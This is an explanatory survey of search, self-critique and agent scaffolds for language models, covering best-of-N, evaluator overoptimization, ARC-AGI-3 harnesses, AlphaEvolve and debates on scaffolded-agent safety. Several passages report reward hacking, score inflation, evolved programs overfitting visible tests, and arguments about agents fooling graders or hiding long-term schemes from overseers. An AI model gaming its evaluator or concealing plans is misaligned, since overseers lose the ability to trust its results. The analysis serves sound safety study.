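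DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into the scoring problem while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to copy AlphaGo's approach. The researchers had the model divide its answers into parts, used Monte Carlo tree search with a value model to find solutions, and repeatedly trained both the language model and the value model on the results. Because text has so many possible continuations, they limited how far each node could extend, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guides every step of the search, but they found it hard to train one that could judge partial answers finely enough. AlphaGo had improved by training successively better value models, which the researchers couldn't reproduce with text.

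This was a failure to train a better model through search. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that tree search can improve the answers of a finished model that has a good value model, and doesn't claim that the training method can never work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used Monte Carlo search to train a reasoning model on problems whose answers a program can check. It extends each node by 256 tokens. In its experiments, longer extensions made the search less likely to find correct solutions.

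### The same compute spent differently

A developer with compute to spare could also draw more independent samples or let the model reason for longer. Which is better depends on the task. Sinha and colleagues tested Gemma 3 on their running-total task, using the same number of tokens either for a chain of thought or for many short answers followed by a majority vote. Voting helped slightly, but far less than the chain of thought, because the task requires a long calculation that a vote among short answers doesn't perform.

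*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher on competition maths with a majority vote over independent attempts than when each attempt could draw on the previous ones. Each attempt was already a long chain of reasoning, so this result doesn't conflict with that of Sinha and colleagues. An attempt that builds on earlier ones may repeat their mistakes, much as Land's hints made candidates more alike.

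Neither comparison includes tree search. There doesn't seem to be a test from 2025 or 2026 that gives tree search, independent samples and longer reasoning the same budget on a current model. Such a test would resolve much of the uncertainty, and results from different papers can't replace it. For example, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports a tree search that solves 81% of Game of 24 puzzles with 15,300 tokens, and describes this as fewer than Tree of Thoughts uses, but Yao and colleagues had reported only 5,500 generated tokens for Tree of Thoughts. Wei and colleagues want researchers to report the compute for proposing, scoring and checking separately, along with the time taken.

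### How unlikely the winning branches were

In most of these systems the model proposed every branch, so the search chose among outputs the model could have produced without it. That is less reassuring the more improbable the winning branches were. The published results don't seem to include those probabilities, although anyone running an open model could record them by adding up the log-probabilities of the steps in each winning branch.

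The trees are too narrow to include many single steps that the model would rarely suggest. *WebOperator* (2025), a later search over web actions, allows three branches at each point. If these are independent draws, an action that the model suggests once in a thousand tries has at most a 0.3% chance of entering the tree at any given point. A whole plan can be much rarer than any of its steps, as the ten-step example showed.

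The Game of 24 gives a rough idea of how rarely a single chain finds these solutions. If a chain finds a solution 3% of the time, a hundred chains all miss it only about 5% of the time. So for most of the 25 or more puzzles that only the tree solved, a single chain probably had less than a 3% chance. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the tree search prompts the model to list different steps, which keeps it from repeating the most likely one.

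In Land's system, about 5% of the solved grids depended on the judges choosing an answer outside the two most common. Counting votes would have solved nearly all the rest. The 29 candidates that included only one correct answer came from three models and several kinds of prompt, so we can't infer that a single proposer had a one in 29 chance of being correct.

An answer that is unlikely for the model can also be ordinary for people. At least two people had solved each of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks within two attempts, so when the judges picked a correct answer that most candidates didn't contain, they brought the system closer to human behaviour. These puzzles can't test norm anchoring, because people have no moral objection to a correct grid.

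## Self-critique and search against an imperfect evaluator

A coloured grid is either right or wrong, but an essay or a business plan usually has no answer key. Somebody or something has to judge it, and the cheapest judge available is the model that wrote it. In *self-refinement*, one model plays both roles:

1. It writes a draft.
2. A second prompt asks it to criticise the draft and perhaps give it a score.
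3. It receives the draft and the criticism, and writes a new draft.
4. The program goes back to step 2, until the critic approves or the rounds run out.

In the simplest version of self-critique, each draft replaces the last one whatever its score, so the loop doesn't select among drafts as best-of-$N$ does. Instead, the loop adds the evaluator's comments to the input for the next draft. As with a chain of thought, this changes the proposer's probabilities, so the limit of $N$ times the original probability doesn't apply.

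### When a second look helps

Self-refinement should help when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when the loop brings in outside information, such as the error message from a crashed program. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which self-refinement significantly improved code. It also cites several, including Huang and colleagues (2023), which found that self-refinement does much less for reasoning and planning.

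A little arithmetic makes sense of this split. Suppose a draft is right with probability $a$. The critic rejects a wrong draft with probability $d$ and a right one with probability $f$, and a rewritten draft is right with probability $r$. After one round the probability of a right answer is

$$a + (1-a)\,d\,r - a\,f\,(1-r).$$

The middle term is the gain from wrong drafts that the model fixes, and the last term is the loss from correct drafts that it spoils. The table assumes that half of all rewritten drafts are correct.

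| Critic | One round, from 60% right | One round, from 95% right | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones | 73% | 92% | 89% |
| Rejects 30% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones | 63% | 91% | 75% |
| Rejects every wrong draft and no right ones | 80% | 98% | 100% |

A mediocre critic can raise the accuracy of a weak model and lower that of a strong one, because a strong model's drafts contain few errors to find and many correct answers to spoil. If the critic keeps reviewing after it has approved a draft, each round brings accuracy closer to the figure in the last column, wherever it started. Stopping at the first approval works better. From a starting accuracy of 95%, it gives about 97% with the better of the two imperfect critics, but the weaker one still lowers accuracy to 92%.

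The formula also assumes that the critic has an independent chance of noticing an error in each round. If the model got the answer wrong because it misunderstands the subject, it will probably approve the same mistake each time, so further rounds won't help. This is a reason to use the external verifiers that Kambhampati proposed, where the language model only suggests plans and a separate program checks them. A loop with a sound verifier corresponds to the last row of the table.

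The work by Huang and colleagues predates reasoning models, which check and revise their answers without a separate prompt. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, earlier errors didn't mislead these models. So a blanket claim that language models can't correct themselves is out of date. The condition in the formula still applies, though, because a reasoning model gains from a second look only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Even GPT-5.2, as a judge in Land's system, missed the right grid in about one case in eight.

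### Drift without training

A wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong whatever the critic's rating, but where quality is a matter of judgement, author and critic can drift away from what people want while their own assessments show steady improvement.

Pan and colleagues tested this on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge, using a human-written rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. In each round, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it. Five rounds produced a sequence of six versions, including the original. The researchers ran each essay under four settings, producing 92 sequences per model.

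They then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same rubric. Three of them scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. Another copy of the model, called the *offline judge*, also scored the essays one at a time, without access to the conversation between author and judge.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the original essays about as people did, but scored the rewritten ones much higher than people did. Its scores stayed high in the last round while the human scores fell. This is called *in-context reward hacking*: the evaluator's score stops tracking true quality within a single conversation, without any change to the weights. Human scores kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, they stopped improving after one round or fell.

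The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, even though it was the same network using the same rubric. This is the most informative result in the paper because it shows that identical weights can't be the whole explanation for the inflated scores, and that something about having taken part in the conversation also changes them. Pan and colleagues suggest that the scores inflate because author and judge are the same model and are vulnerable to the same shortcuts, but the offline judge would be vulnerable to them too.

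The researchers tested four settings, varying whether the author and the judge could each see one previous round or three. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With 23 essays per setting, that is only weak evidence that the gap had disappeared. Still, it suggests that an easy precaution is to have the final draft scored by a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the discussion.

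GPT-4 inflated its scores less than the other model did. People rated its middle drafts lower than the judge did, but their ratings rose again towards the end. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to score inflation, but two models, both now old, are too few to establish a trend. The experiment also never had one model judge another model's drafts.

People and the judge disagreed here about the quality specified in the rubric. A loop can also improve what it measures while causing harm it doesn't measure. In another 2024 experiment, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to make them more engaging. Engagement, as measured with simulated readers, went up, and so did toxicity. The feedback concerned only engagement, so nothing in the loop discouraged toxicity. Each rewrite could be a modest edit that a human copywriter might make, so such a loop can be step-anchored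 without being norm-anchored.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Best-of-$N$ is easier to analyse than a conversation because the candidates don't influence one another. If the evaluator is imperfect, the highest score tends to go to a candidate that it overrates. Economists call this the winner's curse, since the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. When $N$ is small, picking the highest score mostly rules out bad answers. As $N$ grows, the choice increasingly depends on the evaluator's mistakes, so true quality can rise, peak and then fall even though the score keeps rising.

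Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the *hacking threshold*. Their main theorem is that, as $N$ grows, true quality can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a developer can find the peak by checking the true quality of some sample answers. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, does this for best-of-$N$ and two related methods.

The theorem as printed covers any bounded measure of true quality, which seems too strong. Suppose that answers in the bottom half by score are bad, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, those between the 90th and 99.9th are bad, and the top 0.1% are good again. Best-of-$N$ then returns a good answer 61% of the time with 3 draws, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so quality changes direction twice as the number of draws grows. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-$N$ if average quality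 rises and then falls only once as the score increases. That assumption may be reasonable for many reward models, but a developer can't be sure it holds for a particular one.

As $N$ grows without limit, the selected answer approaches the highest-scoring answer that the proposer can produce. If that answer is worse than the average answer selected at some smaller $N$, quality must eventually fall.

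#### The longer tail wins

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the rise and fall of best-of-$N$ performance by comparing the scores of correct and wrong answers. Best-of-$N$ succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one draw to two helps if the correct answer scores higher in more than half of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. For large $N$, the result depends only on whether correct or wrong answers are more common at the extreme top of the scale.

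Suppose correct and wrong answers both have bell-shaped score distributions. If the correct answers' scores have the higher average but the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, accuracy first rises with $N$ and then falls towards zero. In the following example, half of all answers are correct. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

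| Minimum score | How many answers reach it | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 66% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 64% |
| 3 | 1 in 44 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 in 390 | 26% |
| 5 | 1 in 4,300 | 7% |

The winner of best-of-$N$ usually comes from roughly the top $1/N$ of answers by evaluator score, so moving down the table is like raising $N$. With the same model and evaluator, choosing the highest-scoring answer is useful for a handful of draws but worse than picking an answer at random for several thousand.

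Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up as

$$N^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. They present it as a rough guide and not as the exact best $N$. Here it gives about 7, whereas the two tails are actually equal at a score that one answer in 44 reaches. Its main lesson is how sensitive the result is to the spread. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers falls from 1.5 to 1.25, the estimate rises from 7 to almost 3,000. A developer who sees steady improvement up to 100 samples therefore can't infer much about 10,000.

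The paper also proposes a way to decide when to stop sampling without knowing which answers are correct. A program fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes the higher-scoring curve represents the correct answers, and stops early if the formula predicts that more sampling would make results worse. This fails if the evaluator gives wrong answers higher scores on average, because the program then treats them as correct.

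Even when the correct answers have the longer tail, extra samples help much less if the evaluator is imperfect. With a perfect evaluator, doubling the number of draws $N$ squares the failure rate, so 10% becomes 1%. Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate under an imperfect evaluator falls only roughly as a power of $N$, so each doubling divides it by about the same factor.

#### Distrusting unusual answers

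If the evaluator is least reliable on unusual answers, a program can mark those answers down. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this with a small second network, trained on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network's prediction error is larger for answers unlike those it trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The program subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and picks the candidate with the highest result.

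They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The second network was trained only on answers to school maths problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$.

| Basis for selection | School maths | Harder maths | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
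| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the mixed tasks, selecting the highest-reward answer from 512 eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. The answers were ordinary samples from a language model, none written to deceive. A human-trained proposer therefore doesn't protect a weak evaluator, even at a budget any developer could afford.

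The last row is more surprising. Selecting by the penalty alone ignores the reward and takes the most familiar answer, yet it did best on two of the three test sets. On those sets, closeness to the proposer's typical output predicted correctness better than the reward model did. That won't hold everywhere. One of Land's puzzles had a single correct candidate among more than 20, and a preference for the familiar would have discarded it. The penalty lowers the scores of all unusual plans, both excellent ones and ones that exploit the evaluator's errors, so it makes the search safer but less likely to find unusual good plans.

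#### Beam search

An evaluator's errors do more harm when it scores every step. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that beam search, a breadth-first tree search, over-optimized the scores that a model gave its steps.

A calculation suggests why. Suppose one step in 100 contains a flaw that the scorer mistakes for excellence, and a solution takes ten steps. A single unselected solution contains such a flaw 10% of the time. Best-of-16 raises this to 80%, if the scorer always prefers flawed solutions. Drawing 16 candidates for each step and keeping the highest-scoring one also gives 80%, with the same number of generated steps. But this step-by-step search returns a solution with three or more flaws 18% of the time, against 0.2% for best-of-16. Tree search is useful because it can assemble rare combinations of good steps, but it is just as able to assemble combinations of steps that only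 look good.

### Should an agent aim for a grader's approval?

Improving the evaluator and stopping the search earlier both aim to keep the evaluator's errors under control. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) argues that this is hopeless when an actor proposes plans solely to get a high rating from a grader. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor wants a high estimate rather than diamonds, so it will look for a plan that fools the grader into returning an enormous number.

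Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about what she would evaluate as hard work, he gains by deceiving her. A son who cares about working hard may also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for them. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

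Turner doesn't object to evaluating plans. Somebody who thinks of a few options and picks the one that feels best is using a grader without aiming for a high grade. Turner says he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions, and that nearly all the planning happens in the habits that bring those plans to mind. A sensible agent that wants diamonds would also avoid searching where it expects to find plans that would trick it, because being tricked doesn't get it more diamonds.

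By this standard, best-of-$N$ with a language model is a mixed case. The proposer doesn't search for outputs that fool the evaluator, and with three candidates the system resembles Turner's ordinary planner. One commenter used an analogy with pictures to argue that filtering is safer than searching. A program that searched all possible images for the one a face detector rates highest would find meaningless patterns that exploit the detector, but a program that only filters samples from a generator of natural-looking pictures can filter a great many without much risk. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this is too optimistic for text, at least with a weak reward model. With enough samples, choosing the highest-rated one favors outputs that the evaluator overrates, even though no part of the system is aiming for them.

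Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied to Turner that generating only two or three plans doesn't inherently make a system safe. Those plans presumably aren't random, so the question becomes how the system came up with them. Shah considered four answers that a defender might give:

- The plans resemble ones that people or AIs have tried before. He thought this would meaningfully improve safety for a while, but that people would eventually want very novel plans.
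- The plans come from a safe subset. Then somebody has to say what the subset is and why the system would stay inside it.
- The system's values suggest the plans. But its developers may have instilled slightly wrong values.
- Nothing has selected the plans strongly. In that case the system probably isn't very capable.

A language model trained on human text best fits the first answer, that its plans are anchored. Shah's reservation then applies directly. The people who build such systems want solutions nobody has found yet, and they can get them by sampling more widely, scoring more steps or training the proposer.

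Turner and Shah disagreed mainly about imperfect values. Turner thought an agent's values can contain errors that would be unacceptable in a grader. People love their mothers without an exact specification of that love, and a small fault in an agent's concern for diamonds would change its behaviour only in some situations. Shah replied that he worried about a different kind of fault. If the developers accidentally reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures and use all its intelligence to pursue them. He also thought that a grader needn't be perfect, only robust enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors. By the end of the exchange, much of their disagreement was about how hard each design would be to get right. Turner rated the grader design "very very hard" and instilling values moderate to hard, while Shah rated the grader design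 only hard.

Another commenter described how people face this trade-off. The more plans people consider, and the more widely they search, the more likely they are to find an especially good unconventional plan, but also to find one that appeals to them for bad reasons and ends in disaster. They can adjust how widely they search, or improve their judgement so that they can search more safely. The commenter asked whether, after enough of both, it still makes sense to deny that such a person is optimising for a grader. Turner answered that it does, because that person wouldn't want to be handed the plan they would rate highest out of all possible plans, and certainly wouldn't carry it out without examining it.

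The two people in this answer have different motives, but both may still come across the same bad plan. Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, pointed out that humans invent cults and destructive ideologies even though they search only a little and don't want to deceive themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and so encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that this argument raised his estimate of how common such ideas are, but maintained that an agent that looks for them is far worse off than one that finds them by accident.

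Dai also argued that an AI that holds back from searching for the highest-scoring plan would lose in fair competition with one that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because an unrestricted search wastes effort on plans that only exploit flaws in its own evaluator. The experiments with best-of-$N$ support Turner past the point where answer quality peaks, since further search uses more compute and returns worse answers. They support him less where a program can check the result, because developers can then keep improving results by adding samples.

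## Agent scaffolds: loops, tools and many model calls

An agent acts, observes the result and then chooses again, whereas in most of the searches described so far, the program finishes choosing before anything happens in the outside world. The scaffold that runs the agent's loop can be short, since it mainly passes text between a model and some tools.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent to find out why the kitchen throws away so much fish, and to fix it.

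1. The scaffold assembles the model's input: the owner's goal, a description of each tool, and any notes from earlier sessions.
2. The model writes a plan, which is to compare orders with sales and then suggest new quantities. It ends with a *tool call*, a line in a fixed format that requests last month's fish orders.
3. The scaffold recognises the format, fetches the orders and appends them to the input. This is the *observation*.
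4. From the longer input, the model writes its next step. The orders are the same every day, so it requests sales by weekday.
5. The model wants to know which of six suppliers would deliver smaller amounts, so it asks for *sub-agents*. The scaffold starts six new loops, each with one supplier to check and an empty history, and returns only their final reports.
6. The model saves a note that Monday's sales are half of Saturday's. If the input gets too long, the scaffold replaces the older parts with a summary or deletes them.
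7. The loop continues until the model answers without a tool call or the budget runs out.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an early example that Park and colleagues built in 2023. In a simulated town called Smallville, each resident consisted of GPT-3.5, a written backstory and a file of memories. The model rated the importance of each memory, drew general conclusions from the memories, and wrote a plan for the day that it could revise as things happened. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him.

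The loop gives the model real feedback. Without tools, a model reasoning about fish orders has to guess how much the kitchen bought, but with them it can read the actual figure in the order records. The world also serves as an evaluator, because an agent that proposes one action at a time can try another when one fails and stop when one works. Over a whole task, this amounts to retrying until success, which favours shortcuts more as tasks get harder. Unlike simple retrying, the loop keeps each failure in the model's input, where it changes the next proposal.

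Notes and summaries let an agent keep working once the full history is too long for the model's input. Sub-agents divide the work, so no single input has to hold all of it. Each sub-agent also starts without a record of earlier mistakes. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, models made more mistakes when their input contained earlier ones.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's organisers tested it on the same games with two scaffolds, or harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run, and this table rounds the costs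 to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

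The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and replaces long histories with a summary, a process called compaction.

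OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

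Neither change gave the model more candidates or a better evaluator, so the gain came from memory rather than search. It also depends partly on training, because OpenAI's models learn to use their earlier reasoning by being trained with it in the conversation, and the standard harness removes it. A model without that training might gain much less from the adapter.

More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition got its best score with all the extra machinery turned off. By contrast, Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

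ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. Astra wrote search algorithms, planners and models of the rules for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added combat rules and patrol movements. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

Veedrac's fictional predictor also wrote a program to solve its problem, but Astra's programs included a real search. Writing a maze solver is an ordinary step for a human programmer, so the agent is still step-anchored when it writes one. But the solver has no human habits and returns the route that scores best under the rules it contains. The games suit this approach because their rules are fixed and exact, which makes them much easier to program than the behavior of a restaurant's customers.

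### Fifty rounds of selection

Some scaffolds keep the best result so far and start the next round from it. Suppose each round draws $N$ candidates from the proposer and keeps the top scorer. A single round makes any candidate at most $N$ times likelier, and these factors multiply. For a particular sequence of winners $y_1, \dots, y_R$,

$$\pi(y_1,\dots,y_R) \;\le\; N^R \prod_{t=1}^{R} p(y_t \mid y_{t-1}),$$

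where $y_0$ is the starting point. The bounds on KL divergence add up, so after $R$ rounds the total is at most

$$R\left(\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}\right).$$

With 16 candidates per round, the divergence is at most about 1.8 nats after one round and 92 nats after 50. Selection can multiply a run's probability by up to 16 in one round and about $10^{60}$ over 50. Under this bound, a run that would occur once in $10^{60}$ attempts without selection could become the usual outcome. Drawing the same 800 candidates in a single round limits the factor to 800 and the divergence to 5.7 nats.

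Tree search multiplies factors in the same way. It stops when the solution is complete, whereas a developer can keep improving a finished program for as many rounds as the budget allows.

Selecting the best edit in every round can change a program far more than selecting only among finished runs. Suppose each edit changes some property of a program by a random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator rewards higher values. After 50 unselected edits, the total change has a standard deviation of about 7. Keeping the best of 16 edits in each of 50 rounds raises the property by about 88 on average. Making 800 complete runs of 50 unselected edits and keeping the best run raises it by only about 22, using 50 times as many edits.

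In a real search, good edits get harder to find. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs, each lasting 100 rounds, of four systems that improve programs this way. The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on maths tasks, and four on competitive programming. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to that program.

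If each of the 100 rounds tries one edit and the model sees only the program it is editing, the search can make a particular chain of six edits at most about 1.2 billion times likelier than it would be in six unselected edits. This is because there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose which six rounds supply the edits. The limit is far below $10^{60}$ but far above the factor of 100 allowed by one choice among 100 candidates. Real systems can exceed the 1.2 billion limit because they also show the model other programs and their scores, which changes what it proposes.

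### Do evolved programs depart from human methods?

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for better programs over many rounds. They are a good test of what search can do by itself, since the language model's weights stay fixed. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries without training on the target problem. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

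1. A person supplies a starting program and code that scores each new version.
2. The scaffold picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
3. A language model receives these programs and their scores, and proposes changes to the parent.
4. The scaffold makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It adds the result to the database and goes back to step 2.

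FunSearch used millions of model samples to evolve single functions of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. FunSearch's results included new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that only 4 of 140 runs found the claimed result, and describes the search as path-dependent because the model is sensitive to its earlier outputs.

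Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and improved several. They think experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

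Much of the work consists of small changes to familiar methods. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the most common edit was adjusting numerical settings. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted. The researchers also took programs from the middle of maths runs and tuned their settings with a standard method, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final score.

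Even a simple loop can produce new results. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, at a total cost of $28. The loop starts from a standard solver, calls the model once per round and keeps the best version.

Larger changes were less common but more likely to help. Among the edits that Pelleriti and colleagues classified, changes to a program's overall structure had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Adding an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds, though only 104 edits did this. Because a library is a collection of human methods, adding one can change the program a lot without departing much from what people do.

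The matrix result was the first improvement on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it took 15 mutations, which changed the optimizer, the initial weights, the loss function and other settings. These are all standard parts of a machine-learning program, though, and a specialist might well have suggested many of the individual changes.

Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. That seems too strong, because the program before each breakthrough may already have reached 76% or more, so the result doesn't show how unusual the decisive edits were.

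The model's probabilities matter even less when it writes search programs instead of proposing constructions directly. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve mostly in this way. Each program has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and it can test millions of candidates without calling the model again. It can therefore find a construction that the model would practically never have suggested. The search process becomes harder to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the final construction.

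These searches also exploit weaknesses in their evaluators. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming solutions on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its score on the visible tests had improved.

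Setting up a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, though Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to prepare a problem.

### The safety case for scaffolded agents

Some people who worry about AI takeover have nevertheless welcomed scaffolded agents. One argument from 2023 is that such an agent takes steps that humans would rate highly, given how humans understand the goal. The model's predictions of what people would do affect every step, so the agent would avoid a sub-plan that people find unacceptable. Developers don't need to specify a measurable goal, which a system might satisfy in an unintended way. They can also reach a given level of capability with weaker models, connected by steps that people can check.

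Another argument from that year compares imitation, training on results and scaffolding as sources of an agent's goals. Training on results is the worrying source because it may give the model goals that nobody knows about. If the goal comes from the scaffold, developers can read and change it, and they can also read the plans the model writes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar case for goals in plain language. Researchers rewarded a robot for the height of the bottom of a red block, hoping it would learn to stack the block on a blue one. It learned to flip the block over instead. They argue that a language agent told in English to put the red block on the blue one would not treat flipping the block as success.

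They start from Carlsmith's estimate that, if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, there is about a 10% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of it. They think language agents could reduce this to 0.05%, or to 1.9% if the safety benefits are more modest.

These figures depend on the language model not pursuing goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would have little opportunity to do so, because nobody tells it that its answers control an agent. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

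The argument about human-approved steps is strongest when the model has access to the whole plan. A sub-agent that drafts one hygiene complaint may have no information about the complaints against the other restaurants. Someone could still find the pattern in the scaffold's records, but only by reading them together.

A readable goal also matters less if something else decides which candidates are kept. AlphaEvolve's prompt describes the problem in plain language, but the scoring code selects the programs. Developers can apply the same kind of selection to scaffolds themselves. *LabBook* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves the code of coding agents and keeps an archive of the variants. According to the argument about the sources of goals, selecting scaffolds intensively for a fixed task is risky because it could build in goals that nobody wrote down.

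### The prediction that training would take over

One critic replied in 2023 that developers wouldn't keep building agents this way, because breaking tasks into parts had hardly improved performance and Auto-GPT, a popular early agent, didn't really work. The critic expected the fastest progress to come from end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the results of whole tasks in complicated environments. Such training would produce agents that are hard to inspect or align.

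The defender of scaffolds expected end-to-end training to make only a marginal difference, probably a smaller one than training on human feedback. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after a chain of thought and its performance with tools would keep growing. Another participant pointed to Voyager, a Minecraft agent that performed worse when researchers removed parts of its scaffold.

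The critic was largely right about the direction of development. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool. On ARC-AGI-3, the model also made more difference than the harness. Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the standard harness, a gap of 55 points, while Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differed by 37 points. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap between the models, because OpenAI could have changed other things too.

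The defender was right that reasoning and tools would remain important. Developers now combine training and scaffolds by training models to work inside an agent loop. This undermines Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assumption that the model doesn't know its answers control an agent, since a model trained to call tools can easily learn this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had recognised that developers would invest more in reinforcement learning if language agents fell behind.

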